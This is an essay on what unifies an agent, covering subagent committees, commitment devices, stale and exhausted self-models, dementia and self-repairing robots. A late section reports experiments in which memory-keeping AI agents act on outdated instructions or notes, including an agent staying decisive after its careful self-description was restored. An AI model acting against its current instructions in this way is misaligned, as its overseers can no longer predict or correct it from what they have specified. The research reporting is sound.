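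The review illustrates this with Korsgaard's own example of Jeremy, a student who sits down to study but feels restless and goes for a walk. He sees an interesting book in a shop window, meets a friend before he can look at it, and goes to a bar. The noise there gives him a headache, so he leaves without his beer and is in too much pain to study. Korsgaard thinks Jeremy's agency is falling apart, because each impulse undoes the one before. Yet he follows a single principle all evening, to do whatever he most wants at the time. A much more principled student could have the same evening if the book were a rare present for his father and the friend were someone he hoped to marry.

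The review argues that Korsgaard fails to distinguish two kinds of unity. A group is unified in a thin sense if it has any constitution, so that somebody can speak for the whole. It is unified in a fuller sense if its parts also work together. Countries whose constitutions deliberately set one branch of government against another still sign treaties. Similarly, the furniture company's managing director can sign a contract on its behalf while its divisions undo each other's work. If Korsgaard's argument shows that agents need thin unity, she needs another argument to show that they need the fuller kind.

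### One point of view, of any size

The philosopher Carol Rovane defines an agent as a set of beliefs and values held together by a commitment to reason from all of them at once, and she gives the body no special place in this definition. The agent is committed to resolving contradictions, accepting what follows from its beliefs, and ranking its options consistently, so that it can work out what would be best all things considered. It can fall short of this and still have the commitment, as long as it treats the failure as a reason to criticise itself.

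Rovane holds that wherever there is such a commitment, there is an agent. Being born with a human body gives someone the capacity to make the commitment, but keeping it takes effort. It can cover a whole human life, part of one, or parts of several. If the furniture company's directors pool what they know and reason only from the company's beliefs and aims when they meet, their thoughts in those meetings belong to the company's point of view. The rest of each director's life may make up an agent slightly smaller than a human being. Unity in the group therefore usually brings some fragmentation in its members. List and Pettit, by contrast, treat the human members as whole persons who remain so when they join.

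The main difficulty is that people can step back from their roles. Suppose a director realises that the new factory would ruin the town where she lives, and wonders whether to resign. To decide, she has to weigh the company's reasons against her own in a single deliberation, which seems to require a point of view that covers her whole life. Rovane could reply that the director adopts this wider point of view only when such a question arises, and that until then she really is divided. This reply is coherent, but it implies that the number of agents in a boardroom can change when a director begins to question her role.

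### Committees with vetoes

In agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are, a single agent is often defined as a system that maximises a utility function, which gives each outcome a score. The usual argument is that any other system wastes resources or lets others exploit it. Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) gives a counterexample, a system that keeps whichever pizza it has, pepperoni or mushroom, and refuses to swap it for the other. Nobody can make this system pay for a series of trades that leaves it with the pizza it started with. Yet no utility function captures its refusal. If one topping had a higher score, the system would always trade towards it, and if the scores were equal, it would be indifferent to swapping.

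A committee of two describes the system easily. One member cares only about getting pepperoni and the other only about getting mushrooms, and each has a veto. With uᵢ for the utility function of member i, the committee trades A for B only if:

uᵢ(B) ≥ uᵢ(A) for every member i

Both members would trade a pizza with only pepperoni or only mushroom for one with both toppings, but one member or the other blocks any swap between pepperoni and mushroom. Wentworth argues that a committee like this can represent any cycle-free preferences over a finite set of options, though it may need more members.

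Wentworth applies the idea to financial markets, which are hard to exploit but generally have no single utility function. A market's choices depend on how wealth is distributed among its traders, which depends on past events, so the same prices can occur with different holdings. People's choices also depend on their history, and he suggests that a person may be something like a committee too.

The committee is an as-if model, though Wentworth bets that a detailed enough scan of a human brain would find several negotiating optimisers. A committee that nobody can exploit may still be ineffective. If every division of the furniture company had a veto, the company would never make a change that left a division worse off, but it would also reject many changes that would help it overall.

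### Contracts between subagents

Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he credits Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, with persuading him that a committee with vetoes misses gains that its members could have had by making a contract. The example is two friends, John and David, who share a pizza:

| Utility for | Sausage | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy | Cheese |
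|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John refuses to trade mushroom for anchovy, and David refuses to trade anchovy for pepperoni. They could do better by giving up both vetoes, since they could trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni.

The deal has to be fair to both men. Suppose they get one offer an evening. On 20 evenings out of 100 they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on 60 they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. If both men always allowed the swap, David would gain 2 points on each of the 20 evenings and lose 1 on each of the 60, leaving him 20 points worse off. To fix this, they can roll a die when they sign. John gives up his veto whatever the roll, and David gives up his only if the die shows one or two. On average, 20 evenings then move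 from mushroom to anchovy and 20 from anchovy to pepperoni. The net effect is 20 fewer mushroom evenings and 20 more pepperoni evenings, with the same number of anchovy evenings, and each man expects to gain 20 points.

Whatever the die shows, the pair now chooses as if it had one utility function. *Why Not Subagents?* argues more generally that subagents have an incentive to make contracts until the whole system acts as a single maximiser. The argument assumes, among other things, that the subagents agree about which offers are likely and that bargaining does not break down. Bargaining could easily break down between two people on a desert island who expect a boat with room for only one of them, since no later trade could compensate the one left behind.

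The members also plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, which is odd. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who has proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down, raises this objection. If John and David can see that an offer of pepperoni will follow the anchovy, they can accept the anchovy for that reason and need no contract. If they can't see it, they will never know what they missed, so they will feel no pressure to change. Thornley grants that a designer with foresight might complete the preferences of a system that lacks it. His objection is a good reply to the claim that every capable committee must turn into a single maximiser. The example still shows how parts with different aims can come to act as one, which takes an agreement that they keep. A shared table of everyone's utilities helps them write that agreement,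 but they already knew each other's tastes accurately while they were still vetoing.

### Agents made of agents

Even if some parts do make an agreement, we need to know when the result is an agent in its own right. Jan Kulveit, who works on AI alignment, discusses this in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), a dialogue with the AI model Claude. He has no full answer, but in practice he asks whether treating the collective as an agent helps us predict it. It usually does for a corporation and rarely does for a crowd in a shopping centre. This test relies on Dennett's intentional stance, so its weakness is that a system can pass if describing it as an agent is useful, even when its parts are not reconciled at all.

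Kulveit wants a mathematical theory to replace this test, in the way that game theory replaced scattered advice about war and gambling. He sets three requirements:

- The whole and its parts must be the same kind of mathematical object. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract fails, because a contract is not an agent.
- The theory must cover realistic situations, including those in which the whole gains agency at its parts' expense, as when a company sets out to make its employees more loyal.
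- The objects must have something like beliefs and goals, and not just available actions.

Existing theories each meet some of these requirements. Game theory includes goals, for example, but usually treats a coalition as a different kind of thing from a player. Kulveit finds active inference promising because it describes everything in terms of beliefs. He also hopes a good theory could distinguish a person who suppresses some of her motives from one whose motives cooperate.

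A reader of the dialogue suggested a small formal test for collective aims. Two players each choose heads, choose tails, or toss a coin. Suppose both toss. Taken alone, each can be described as having an aim. A player who wants the results to match, and thinks the other will counter any fixed choice, does best by tossing. But no shared aim makes it uniquely best for both to toss, because the four results are then equally likely, and for any utility function u:

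[u(HH) + u(HT) + u(TH) + u(TT)] / 4 ≤ the largest of the four

The pair could do at least as well by choosing the best combination outright. So there can be two agents here without a third made up of both. If both players choose heads, their choices fit a shared aim of getting two heads. But so would the choices of two strangers who both happened to choose heads, so passing the test is not evidence that the players have coordinated.

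### Present and future selves

An agreement to give up a veto is worth little if the person who signs it goes back on it the next day, and people often do go back on agreements with themselves. Suppose staying in bed is worth 6 points at once, and getting up early is worth 10 points a day later. Many experiments suggest that people and other animals discount future rewards hyperbolically, which in a simple form means dividing a reward's value by 1 + t, where t is the delay in days:

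| When the person compares them | Staying in bed | Getting up |
|---|---|---|
| A day ahead | 6/2 = 3 | 10/3 ≈ 3.3 |
| That morning | 6/1 = 6 | 10/2 = 5 |

The person plans to get up and then stays in bed. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that people who discount exponentially, multiplying value by the same factor for each day of delay, don't reverse their plans in this way, because the ratio between the values of the two options never changes. Someone who knows that she discounts hyperbolically can use this accurate self-model to constrain her future self, for example by putting her alarm clock on the far side of the room.

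In an example from Parfit, a young Russian nobleman who is a socialist will one day inherit large estates and intends to give them to the peasants. He expects to grow conservative, so he signs a contract to give the land away that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks. In *Self-Constitution*, Korsgaard diagnoses a civil war in his soul, because he treats his later reasons as obstacles to get around, not as reasons. *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* replies that even a supremely virtuous person might have good evidence that her character will decline, and might then have a duty to limit the damage. If so, plotting against a future self can be the right thing to do, and the nobleman's conflict comes from a change of values that better reasoning today might not prevent.

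Selves can also fail to cooperate when they all want the same thing. Suppose a novelist gets 2 points for a day on which she works well and goes to bed early, 1 point for a day on which she works badly and stays up late to make up for it, and nothing for a day on which she doesn't write. Each day counts for 0.9 times as much as the day before. She believes that if she ever takes an early night, she will lose her discipline and never write again. Her options are worth:

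- late nights for ever: 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10
- one early night, then no more writing: 2
- early nights for ever: 2 × 10 = 20

Given her belief, staying up late is the best choice for her and for each of her future selves. She can go years without finding out whether the belief is true, because she never tests it by going to bed early. It may well be true, if she has made a habit of giving up after one lapse. In that case, her model of herself would be accurate and her aims would never change, but she would still get only half the points she could have had.

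The weakness in this pattern is that after an early night, her next self would have to carry out the threat and stop writing, even though that self would gain by writing anyway. Game theorists call such a threat non-credible. Still, people do sometimes carry out threats like this against themselves, as when someone breaks a diet at lunch and then eats badly for the rest of the month.

### Can a self-model create the unity it describes?

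The novelist's case suggests that it can. Let r be the probability, in her own estimate, that after one early night she would go on taking early nights and writing well. If she doesn't, she stops writing. An early night is then worth:

2 + 0.9 × 20 × r = 2 + 18r

This is more than 10 when r is greater than 4/9, or about 44 percent. If something raises her estimate from 30 to 50 percent, she will take the early night. If her later selves share the new estimate, they will have the same reason to carry on, so her belief becomes true because she holds it, even though it began as little better than a guess. A recovering alcoholic who thinks of himself as someone who doesn't drink may rely on a similar effect. He doesn't have to calculate how tonight's drink would affect his future selves, because the description gives all of them the same rule against drinking.

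Groups have descriptions like this too. Suppose the furniture company's chart includes the line "The operations director settles disputes about delivery dates." The line is true only while the divisions take their disputes to her and accept her decisions. If they do this partly because the line is on the chart, the chart helps create the arrangement it describes. A constitution helps create one of Korsgaard's states in the same way. The list of bonuses is different, because everyone can know it perfectly without becoming more united.

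A shared self-model can make the parts act as one only if they have some reason to follow it. The novelist's selves all want the book finished, and each needs only to trust the others. The nobleman couldn't keep his older self a socialist merely by predicting that he would stay one. The managers might ignore the line about the operations director as long as they earned more by doing so.

Unity that seems to come from a self-model may also have another source. A company might settle its disputes because the owner changed the bonuses, and only then print a chart that describes how disputes are now settled. The owner could test the chart's effect by leaving the bonuses alone and adding the line about the operations director in a random half of the company's branches. If disputes then reached her more often in those branches than in the others, and the divisions followed her decisions, the line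 would have helped to produce the unity. A stronger test would be to name a different person on each division's copy. If the divisions were relying on the chart, they should start taking their disputes to different people, and coordination should get worse. If nothing changed, they were probably following a habit or an incentive that the chart only recorded.

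## Stale models

The furniture company's chart helps its divisions only while it is up to date. If the operations director retires and nobody updates the chart, the divisions will keep sending her their disputes about delivery dates. Nobody will read the messages, and the late orders will remain delayed.

A model goes stale like this when its target changes, no correction takes effect, and the system keeps acting on the old content. The correction may never arrive, as when nobody tells the divisions about the retirement. It may also arrive but have no effect, as when everyone gets an email about the retirement but the divisions keep following the printed chart.

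### A record that nobody updates

Suppose a factory robot has either a gripper or a suction cup at the end of its arm, with equal chance. Each night there is a probability of 0.1 that technicians swap one for the other. On the first day the controller records the tool correctly, and it never checks again. This record is a very small self-model, and the probability that it is still right after n nights is:

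P = (1 + 0.8ⁿ) / 2

The record's advantage over a coin toss shrinks by a fifth each night. The information it carries about the present tool, in bits, is:

I = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

| Nights since the check | Chance that the record is right | Bits about the present tool | Bits about the first day's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.53 | 1 |
| 5 | 66% | 0.08 | 1 |
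| 10 | 55% | 0.008 | 1 |

The record itself stays the same throughout, and it always identifies the tool that the arm had on the first day. After five nights it is still right about two-thirds of the time, but it has lost more than nine-tenths of its information about the present. If the controller plans its grasps from the record, it will use the wrong technique almost half the time by the tenth night. (If the technicians swapped the tool on most nights, the record would usually be wrong the next morning and would harm the robot, like the memory of the forager that goes to the wrong place.)

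The scrambling test can make a model this old look unused. If we swapped records among many such robots on the tenth night, they would succeed about as often as before, because the records barely match the tools. Yet every controller would still be reading its record. To detect that, we would have to rewrite a record and see whether the arm changes its grasp.

### Error, slow correction and no correction

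Suppose the controller looks at the tool once a week. Its record is certain to be right just after it looks and has a 63 percent chance of being right six nights later. On average, the record is right on 78 percent of days as long as the controller keeps looking weekly. If it stops looking, the record's accuracy falls towards 50 percent.

A record can also be wrong even if the tool has not changed. If dirt on the camera makes a suction cup look like a gripper, the record is wrong from the start, and a clear view of the tool will correct it.

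On any one day, all of these robots might have the same wrong record. To tell them apart, we need to know what the record was like before and what happens to it when good evidence arrives:

| | Was the record right before? | What does good evidence do? |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Perhaps never | Removes the mistake |
| Slow correction | Yes | Changes the record, but late |
| No correction | Yes | Nothing, or it never arrives |

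### The energy cost of useless memory

Old information can also waste energy. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, consider a small system, such as a molecule in a cell, whose surroundings stay at a fixed temperature. An outside signal x keeps changing, and the system's state s responds to it. At each step, the signal changes first, which does work on the system, and the system then relaxes towards equilibrium. Two quantities describe what the state tells us about the signal:

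memory: I_mem(t) = I(s_t ; x_t)  
predictive power: I_pred(t) = I(s_t ; x_t₊₁)

Memory is information about the signal now, and predictive power is information about the signal one step later. Still and colleagues call the difference nostalgia, and prove that it equals the average work wasted while the signal changes:

W_diss / (k_B T) = I_mem(t) − I_pred(t)

Here T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Information is in natural units (nats), so one bit is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

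The proof is short. The system's free energy, the part that could still do useful work, is its average energy minus k_B T times the entropy of its state given the signal. While the signal changes, the state stays put, so all the work goes into the system's energy. The wasted work is the work done minus the gain in free energy. The energy terms cancel and leave only the rise in entropy:

W_diss / (k_B T) = H(s_t | x_t₊₁) − H(s_t | x_t)

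Nostalgia is memory minus predictive power. The system can waste more energy while it relaxes, so the total nostalgia over a whole process sets a minimum on the energy wasted.

Nostalgia is different from the old information in the robot's record. For comparison, let s be the record and x the tool. On the first day, memory is 1 bit and predictive power is 0.53 bits, so nostalgia is 0.47 bits. Five nights later, memory is 0.08 bits and predictive power is 0.05 bits, so nostalgia is 0.03 bits. The record still carries one bit about the first day, but memory and predictive power don't include it because they cover only the present and the next step. A very stale record therefore has little nostalgia at each step. The loss totals 0.92 bits by the fifth night, most of it in the first few.

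At room temperature, one bit of nostalgia wastes at least 0.017 electronvolts, about a thirtieth of the energy a cell gets from one molecule of its fuel, ATP. This could matter to a molecular motor that runs on ATP, but a robot wastes vastly more energy when it drops a crate.

*On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) treats the result as a powerful argument that predictive agents will emerge wherever there is pressure to use energy efficiently. But a system that retains nothing about the signal has no nostalgia, so it can avoid this kind of waste without predicting anything. Still and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to systems with some memory. They also assume that the system does not affect the signal, which leaves out acting on the surroundings, the main thing agents do.

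### Brain maps after amputation

The somatosensory cortex, a strip of the brain that responds to touch, contains a map of the body. For decades many neuroscientists believed that this map changes drastically after someone loses an arm, and that the neighbouring face area takes over the missing hand's territory. Most of the human evidence came from comparing amputees with other people, so nobody knew what each amputee's map had looked like before the amputation.

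In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025) scanned the brains of three adults twice before a planned arm amputation and again three and six months after it. One was scanned again after a year and a half, and another after five years. Sixteen people with both arms had scans over a similar period. In the scanner, participants moved single fingers, their lips or their toes on cue. After the operation, the three amputees tried to move the fingers of the phantom hand. These attempts contracted muscles in the remaining part of the arm and activated the brain in a way that merely imagining the movement did not.

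| Participant | Correlation of finger patterns, before and six months after | Accuracy of a finger-identifying program trained on the earlier scans | Time of that test |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.68 to 0.90 | 90% | 1.5 years |
| P2 | 0.80 to 0.85 | 67% | 5 years |
| P3 | 0.88 to 0.91 | 89% | 6 months |

The lips did not take over the hand's area of the brain. The hand and lip maps also resembled those of 26 people who had lost an arm an average of 23.5 years earlier. Kikkert, Kolasinski and colleagues had also found maps of individual missing fingers decades after amputation (*Revealing the neural fingerprints of a missing hand*, 2016). The patterns for different fingers had become somewhat less distinct in P2 and P3 by their last scans, though Schone and colleagues think the long gap between scans could explain this. Three people is a small sample, but each person's earlier scans make a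 much better comparison than scans of other people.

Schone and colleagues conclude that the cortex supports a resilient "model" of the body. The participants knew that they had lost an arm, but their cortical map of the body had not changed to reflect the loss.

Whether the map is stale depends on what it is used for. It is out of date as a map of the limbs a person has, but it is still accurate as a record of which finger the person is trying to move. Schone and colleagues point out that this could help designers of brain–computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into commands for a machine such as an artificial hand.

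### The petrified self

Many people with Alzheimer's disease are unaware of how much their abilities have declined. *The Petrified Self 10 Years After* (Lenzoni, Morris and Mograbi, 2020) reviews evidence for one explanation. Someone forgets a saucepan on the stove, then forgets the lapse because the disease damages the formation of new memories. The lapse never enters their long-term knowledge of themselves, so when asked about their memory, they answer from older knowledge, which was accurate before the illness.

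In one experiment in the review, people with Alzheimer's could notice how badly they were doing on a test, and they estimated their own memory more accurately just after it than before. An hour later, their estimates had returned to the old level. In another study, memory training improved people's performance, yet they still overestimated how well they would do.

Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues (2016), in *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation*, doubt that forgetting is the whole explanation. They compare two patients:

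- K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's, rated her personality as her family said it had been before the illness. She could describe her daughter's personality but not that of a caregiver she had known for two and a half years.
- K.C. lost all his memories of personal events in a motorcycle accident and could form no new ones. The accident also changed his personality. More than ten years later, his ratings of himself matched his mother's description of his present personality and not his earlier one.

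K.R. fits the petrified-self account well, but K.C.'s case shows that severe amnesia need not leave people with an outdated view of themselves. Juskenaite and colleagues suggest that someone like K.C. may not retrieve a description of himself from memory. To judge whether he is independent, he could imagine facing a problem and notice whether he feels inclined to solve it alone. Because he would work out his self-description afresh each time, it would not go stale. The researchers think K.R. may have been able to do this too, but could not see how her behaviour would look to others. Nobody has yet tested the proposal directly in people with amnesia.

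Another study in their review found that people with early Alzheimer's described themselves in a way that matched neither their relatives' account of their present personality nor the account of their past one. If their self-models had only been out of date, their descriptions should have matched the past account, so the models seem to have been wrong in some other way.

Patients with other dementias can also give outdated answers. *Neural substrates of socioemotional self-awareness in neurodegenerative disease* reports on people with two diseases that affect the frontal and temporal lobes. On average, they rated their concern for others almost exactly as high as relatives said it had been before the illness. But the spread was wide, so the match may be poor for many patients.

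Some people do revise their view of themselves. *Trajectories of cognitive and perceived functional decline in people with dementia* followed people with mild to moderate dementia for two years. The participants' ratings of their own ability to do everyday tasks fell at about the same rate as their scores on cognitive tests. Relatives and other informants reported a steeper decline. The participants may have lowered their ratings too slowly, or the informants may have exaggerated.

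At the earliest stage of the Alzheimer's spectrum, people often complain of memory problems that standard tests do not detect. *Trajectories of Self-Awareness Across the Alzheimer's Disease Spectrum* (Tsouvala, Moraitou and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern in a review of 42 studies. An outdated self-model can't explain it, because that would make people too confident in their memory. Anxiety might make them overestimate their difficulties, or they may be noticing changes that the tests miss. Only 14 of the 42 studies followed the same people over time, so it is hard to say how one stage turns into the next.

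### Outdated self-models and agency

K.R. was clearly still an agent. *Research Advance Directives*, an article on the ethics of dementia research, describes a study of 78 adults with Alzheimer's. Those with greater impairment used less language, but their rate of pronoun use did not differ significantly. Participants could also recognise themselves in photographs, even when they had forgotten posing for them minutes earlier. Lenzoni and colleagues use "petrified" to describe what people say about themselves when asked, and stress that it does not mean these people are dead inside or unable to change. They may remain aware of their bodies into the last stages of the disease, and may change how they behave without being able to explain why.

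Stale self-models are a decisive objection to any theory that requires an agent to have an accurate self-model. Someone who starts cooking a complicated dinner because she used to be good at it is acting for her own reasons, even if she can't finish. On the 2009 account, she needs no self-model to be an agent. On Ismael's account, a ship still governs itself when its crew have marked the wrong position on the chart, though it may run aground.

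An agent with an outdated self-model can achieve less. The cook still decides what to attempt based on what she believes about her abilities, but that belief no longer predicts the results well. How much this matters depends on which part of the model is out of date. She could be wrong about her memory but right about everything else she needs to know to spend the afternoon gardening.

### Robots that rebuild their self-models

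The limping robot in Metzinger's example corrects its self-model after an injury. Its builders reported in 2006 that it starts remodelling when it receives unexpected sensor readings or a signal from outside. It cannot check its candidate models against its true shape, so it relies on how much they disagree with one another. In the builders' tests, models that disagreed more also tended to be less accurate.

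The builders compared this method with two versions in which the robot moved at random. Each version had 30 trials of 16 movements, both before and after the damage:

| | Movements chosen to settle disagreements | Random movements |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that found the right body plan before the damage | 13 of 30 | 7 and 8 of 30 |
| Average error in the length of the broken leg | 2.2 cm | 5.6 and 4.6 cm |

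The broken leg was 9.7 centimetres long, so a typical error with random movements was about half its length. Choosing the right experiment helped a lot, but even the better method failed to find the correct body plan in more than half of the trials. The builders gave the robot the best model from those trials before they damaged it. From then on, the robot could change the limb lengths in its model but not how the limbs were connected. This was enough for this injury but would not be enough for every injury.

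More recent robots get their evidence in other ways. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (a 2026 survey) describes a legged robot that learns a model of how its body moves from a single camera mounted on it, then detects damage by continually comparing the model's predictions with what the camera records. *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) uses the outdated behaviour as evidence. The damaged robot keeps walking with the gait designed for its intact body while its motion sensors record the result. A program uses these recordings and simulations of likely damage to identify the missing parts. The robot makes no random test movements, since these could damage it further.

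Correcting a stale self-model also takes time. *Fast and Modular Whole-Body Lagrangian Dynamics of Legged Robots with Changing Morphology* (2025) notes that after damage, a neural-network model of a robot's body needs new data and retraining, and cannot predict the robot's motion in real time until then. The paper proposes modular equations that adjust to changes in the body without being rederived.

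A robot can recover from damage without correcting a self-model. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) contrasts self-modelling with control adaptation, in which the robot searches directly for movements that work. Self-modelling needs more data but copes with very large changes. Control adaptation often depends on the damaged robot still behaving much like a simulation of the intact one. After minor damage, then, a robot might learn to limp while its self-model still describes its legs as intact.

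### Does having a model mean correcting it?

One participant in an online exchange about how to define agency proposed that an agent has its own model only if it stores, runs and maintains the model inside its own boundary. Under this proposal, we should widen the boundary if some of that work happens elsewhere, so a thermostat would be an agent only together with the process that created it.

The other participant answered that having a model means correcting it systematically from experience, at least reasonably well, but that not all of the correcting machinery has to be inside the agent. For example, a student keeps her knowledge accurate with the help of notebooks and teachers, and a new edition of a textbook depends on many people besides its author.

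It seems better to treat correction as a way of keeping a model accurate than as a requirement for having one. A system could then go on having and using a model after correction stops. If K.R. stopped having a model of her personality when she stopped correcting it, we could not say that she answered from an outdated one. Requiring correction has some appeal because it would exclude the rock on the beach, whose states would go on alternating in the same way if the rhythm of the waves changed. But it would not clearly exclude the bicycle spring, whose length always follows the ground.

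The second participant is more convincing about where the machinery that maintains a model can be. A ship's crew get corrections to their chart from a hydrographic office, which surveys the coast. If we widened the ship's boundary to include everything that maintains its chart, the office would be part of every ship that buys its charts. We can instead leave the boundary at the hull and say that the ship depends on the office. If the office closed, the crew would still be steering by the chart as it slowly went stale.

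### Drift in persistent AI agents

Some AI agents keep memories from one session to the next, so an old instruction can keep affecting them after someone removes it. Tallam (2026) tested this in *Layered Mutability* with an agent built on GPT-4.1-mini, a small language model from 2025. The agent started with a self-description that included instructions to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with a description of a decisive agent that gives few caveats, let the agent store memories of conversations with users who wanted quick answers, and then restored the original description without deleting the memories.

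The agent then gave advice on five tasks, such as whether to install an urgent security patch. A second model scored its answers from 1 to 7:

| Self-description | Memories | How decisive the answers were | How well they matched the current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive | Kept | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Careful again | Kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

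Tallam measures how much of the change survived:

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

About two-thirds of the shift remained after the self-description had returned to normal, so anyone who read only the description would have wrongly expected a careful agent.

Tallam calls the experiment preliminary, since it used one family of models and a handful of tasks. It also lacks an important comparison with an agent that had the careful description throughout. That agent might have become just as decisive after the same stored conversations, because the users in them had asked outright for the agent to remember that they valued speed. In that case, the memories would be an accurate record of what the users wanted, and the experiment would show a conflict between two instructions more than the after-effects of an old identity.

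Larger tests have examined agents' models of their users. In one scenario from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user says that he cycles to work and, months later, that he has broken his leg. He never says that he has stopped cycling, but an assistant that plans his commute should work it out. The benchmark has 400 such scenarios and tests whether the assistant recognises that the old information is out of date, resists a question that assumes it, and acts on the change without a reminder. The best model tested, in spring 2026, got 55.2 percent right overall. Models often retrieved the new evidence but failed to act on it. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) describes a repair that raised a score on this benchmark from 0.686 to 0.736 but brought no gain on a harder set of cases.

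Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, distinguished agents that had no correcting signal from agents that had one and ignored it. They tested four small models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The models followed an outdated note 92 to 100 percent of the time when they had nothing else to go on. When the prompt also contained a current entry from an official calendar, the smallest model followed the old note 19 percent of the time and the others almost never did.

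The result changed when Hu and Ramachandran made the old note look more trustworthy, for example by giving it a later date than the calendar entry. In the most misleading version, the four models, from smallest to largest, followed the note 63, 72, 93 and 100 percent of the time. The larger models could read the dates correctly, and a note that seemed even one day newer was enough to sway them. They were updating on false evidence about which information was current, so this is closer to error than to a failure to correct. All four models were almost always right when the conflict was settled before they had to choose. An agent's software could settle such conflicts, so the correction would happen outside the language model but still inside the agent.

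## Exhausted models

A robot's controller can correct an outdated record of the robot's tool by looking again, but only if it has an entry for the current tool. Suppose the technicians replace the factory robot's gripper with a magnet, but its controller can record only "gripper" or "suction cup". Either entry will be wrong, however often the controller looks and however clear its view.

New data cannot repair this record, so it is exhausted rather than stale. A system can run out of possibilities to consider or run out of things to do, and either can happen without the other.

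### When no possibility is left

Virgo and colleagues represent beliefs as sets of possible states, and these sets can become empty. Suppose an observer attributes to a small machine a model in which a hidden number is 1, 2 or 3 and never changes, and a sensor correctly reports whether the number is odd or even.

| Sensor reading | Numbers still possible |
|---|---|
| None yet | {1, 2, 3} |
| Odd | {1, 3} |
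| Even | ∅ (the empty set) |

Neither 1 nor 3 is even, so the second reading rules out both. Virgo and colleagues call such a reading "subjectively impossible", because it cannot occur according to the system's beliefs and model. If the observer matches a state of the machine with the empty set, the machine has "absurd" beliefs in that state.

Consistent updating requires the machine's next belief to include everything that the evidence leaves open. After the first reading, the evidence leaves {1, 3} open, so the machine cannot move to a state that the observer matches with {2}. After the second reading, the evidence leaves only the empty set, which is a subset of every set. The model no longer constrains what the machine does next, because the interpretation would be consistent whether the machine moved to {2}, stayed at {1, 3} or went back to {1, 2, 3}.

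The attributed goals can also stop mattering, because a successful regulator must want everything it believes possible, and a machine with absurd beliefs meets this condition whatever it wants. The machine keeps running, since its wiring determines its next state, but an observer who keeps the old model can no longer use it to predict that state.

The good regulator theorem of Virgo and colleagues avoids this problem by taking the beliefs from a regulating set in the system's actual environment. A system that starts inside this set never gets an impossible reading. But their definition of a model also allows the attributed model to differ from the actual environment, and then the problem can arise.

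A machine can also avoid the contradiction by resetting to {1, 2, 3} after every reading. "Even" then leaves {2}, and no reading is ever impossible. But the machine cannot detect that its supposedly fixed number has been both odd and even.

### Learners whose hypotheses exclude the truth

A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a probability and adjusts the probabilities as evidence arrives. If every hypothesis gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, the learner never runs out of hypotheses, but it can become almost certain of a false one.

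Suppose a robot's self-model contains two hypotheses about its gripper. Sound pads hold three boxes out of four, and worn pads hold one out of four. In fact, the technicians have fitted a new kind of pad that holds one box out of two. If the robot starts with even odds, each box it holds multiplies the odds of "sound" by three, and each box it drops divides them by three:

odds of sound to worn = 3^(held − dropped)

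When the robot has held ten more boxes than it has dropped, it puts the odds that its pads are sound at 59,049 to 1. But holding and dropping are equally likely, so drops will eventually outnumber holds by just as many, and later holds will lead again. The robot will keep alternating between near-certainty that its pads are sound and near-certainty that they are worn for as long as it works. *Embedded Agency* lists endless oscillation among the things that can go wrong when none of a learner's hypotheses is true, along with badly calibrated probabilities and bad estimates of hidden variables.

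The learner does keep one guarantee. Suppose we score each prediction by its loss, −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened. For any hypothesis h with starting probability π(h):

learner's total loss ≤ total loss of h + log₂(1/π(h))

The robot started with a probability of one half for each hypothesis, so its predictions can never be more than one bit worse in total than those of the better hypothesis. But both hypotheses predict poorly, and always predicting a one-half chance would beat either by about 0.2 bits per box on average. The guarantee also covers only the robot's predictions, not its actions. *Embedded Agency* notes that even for AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, the existing proofs that it acts well assume that the truth is among its hypotheses.

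*Embedded Agency* argues that any agent inside its world faces this problem. Since the agent can't hold a fully detailed model even of itself, it can't store one complete hypothesis about the world, let alone a collection to choose from.

The argument depends on what counts as storing a hypothesis. *Embedded Agency* allows that a small agent might know the true laws of physics and the initial conditions but be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. An ordinary Bayesian learner could not use that knowledge, because it needs each hypothesis to give definite probabilities for what it will observe. A hypothesis can also be true without being detailed. "These pads hold half the boxes" takes up little memory, and the robot needs nothing more to predict how often it will drop one. So a small agent can still have good hypotheses for some tasks, even though it must do without the complete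 truth.

Self-reference can prevent a model from being correct even when memory is not the problem. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, someone is mapping the final route of a road still under construction. The builders will see the map and choose a different route, so no map that commits to one route can be correct.

Reflective oracles offer a mathematical way around this problem. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle, and it answers at random where a definite answer would lead to a paradox. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to design idealised agents whose hypotheses do include the truth. Each agent treats itself as part of the universe it is learning about, and predicts its own actions and observations. Its hypotheses cover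 all computable universes, and several such agents can form consistent predictions of one another.

This shows that being part of the world does not by itself prevent an agent from reaching the truth. But *Embedded Agency* points out that rational agents based on reflective oracles need unlimited processing power, so the argument from size still applies to agents that anyone could build.

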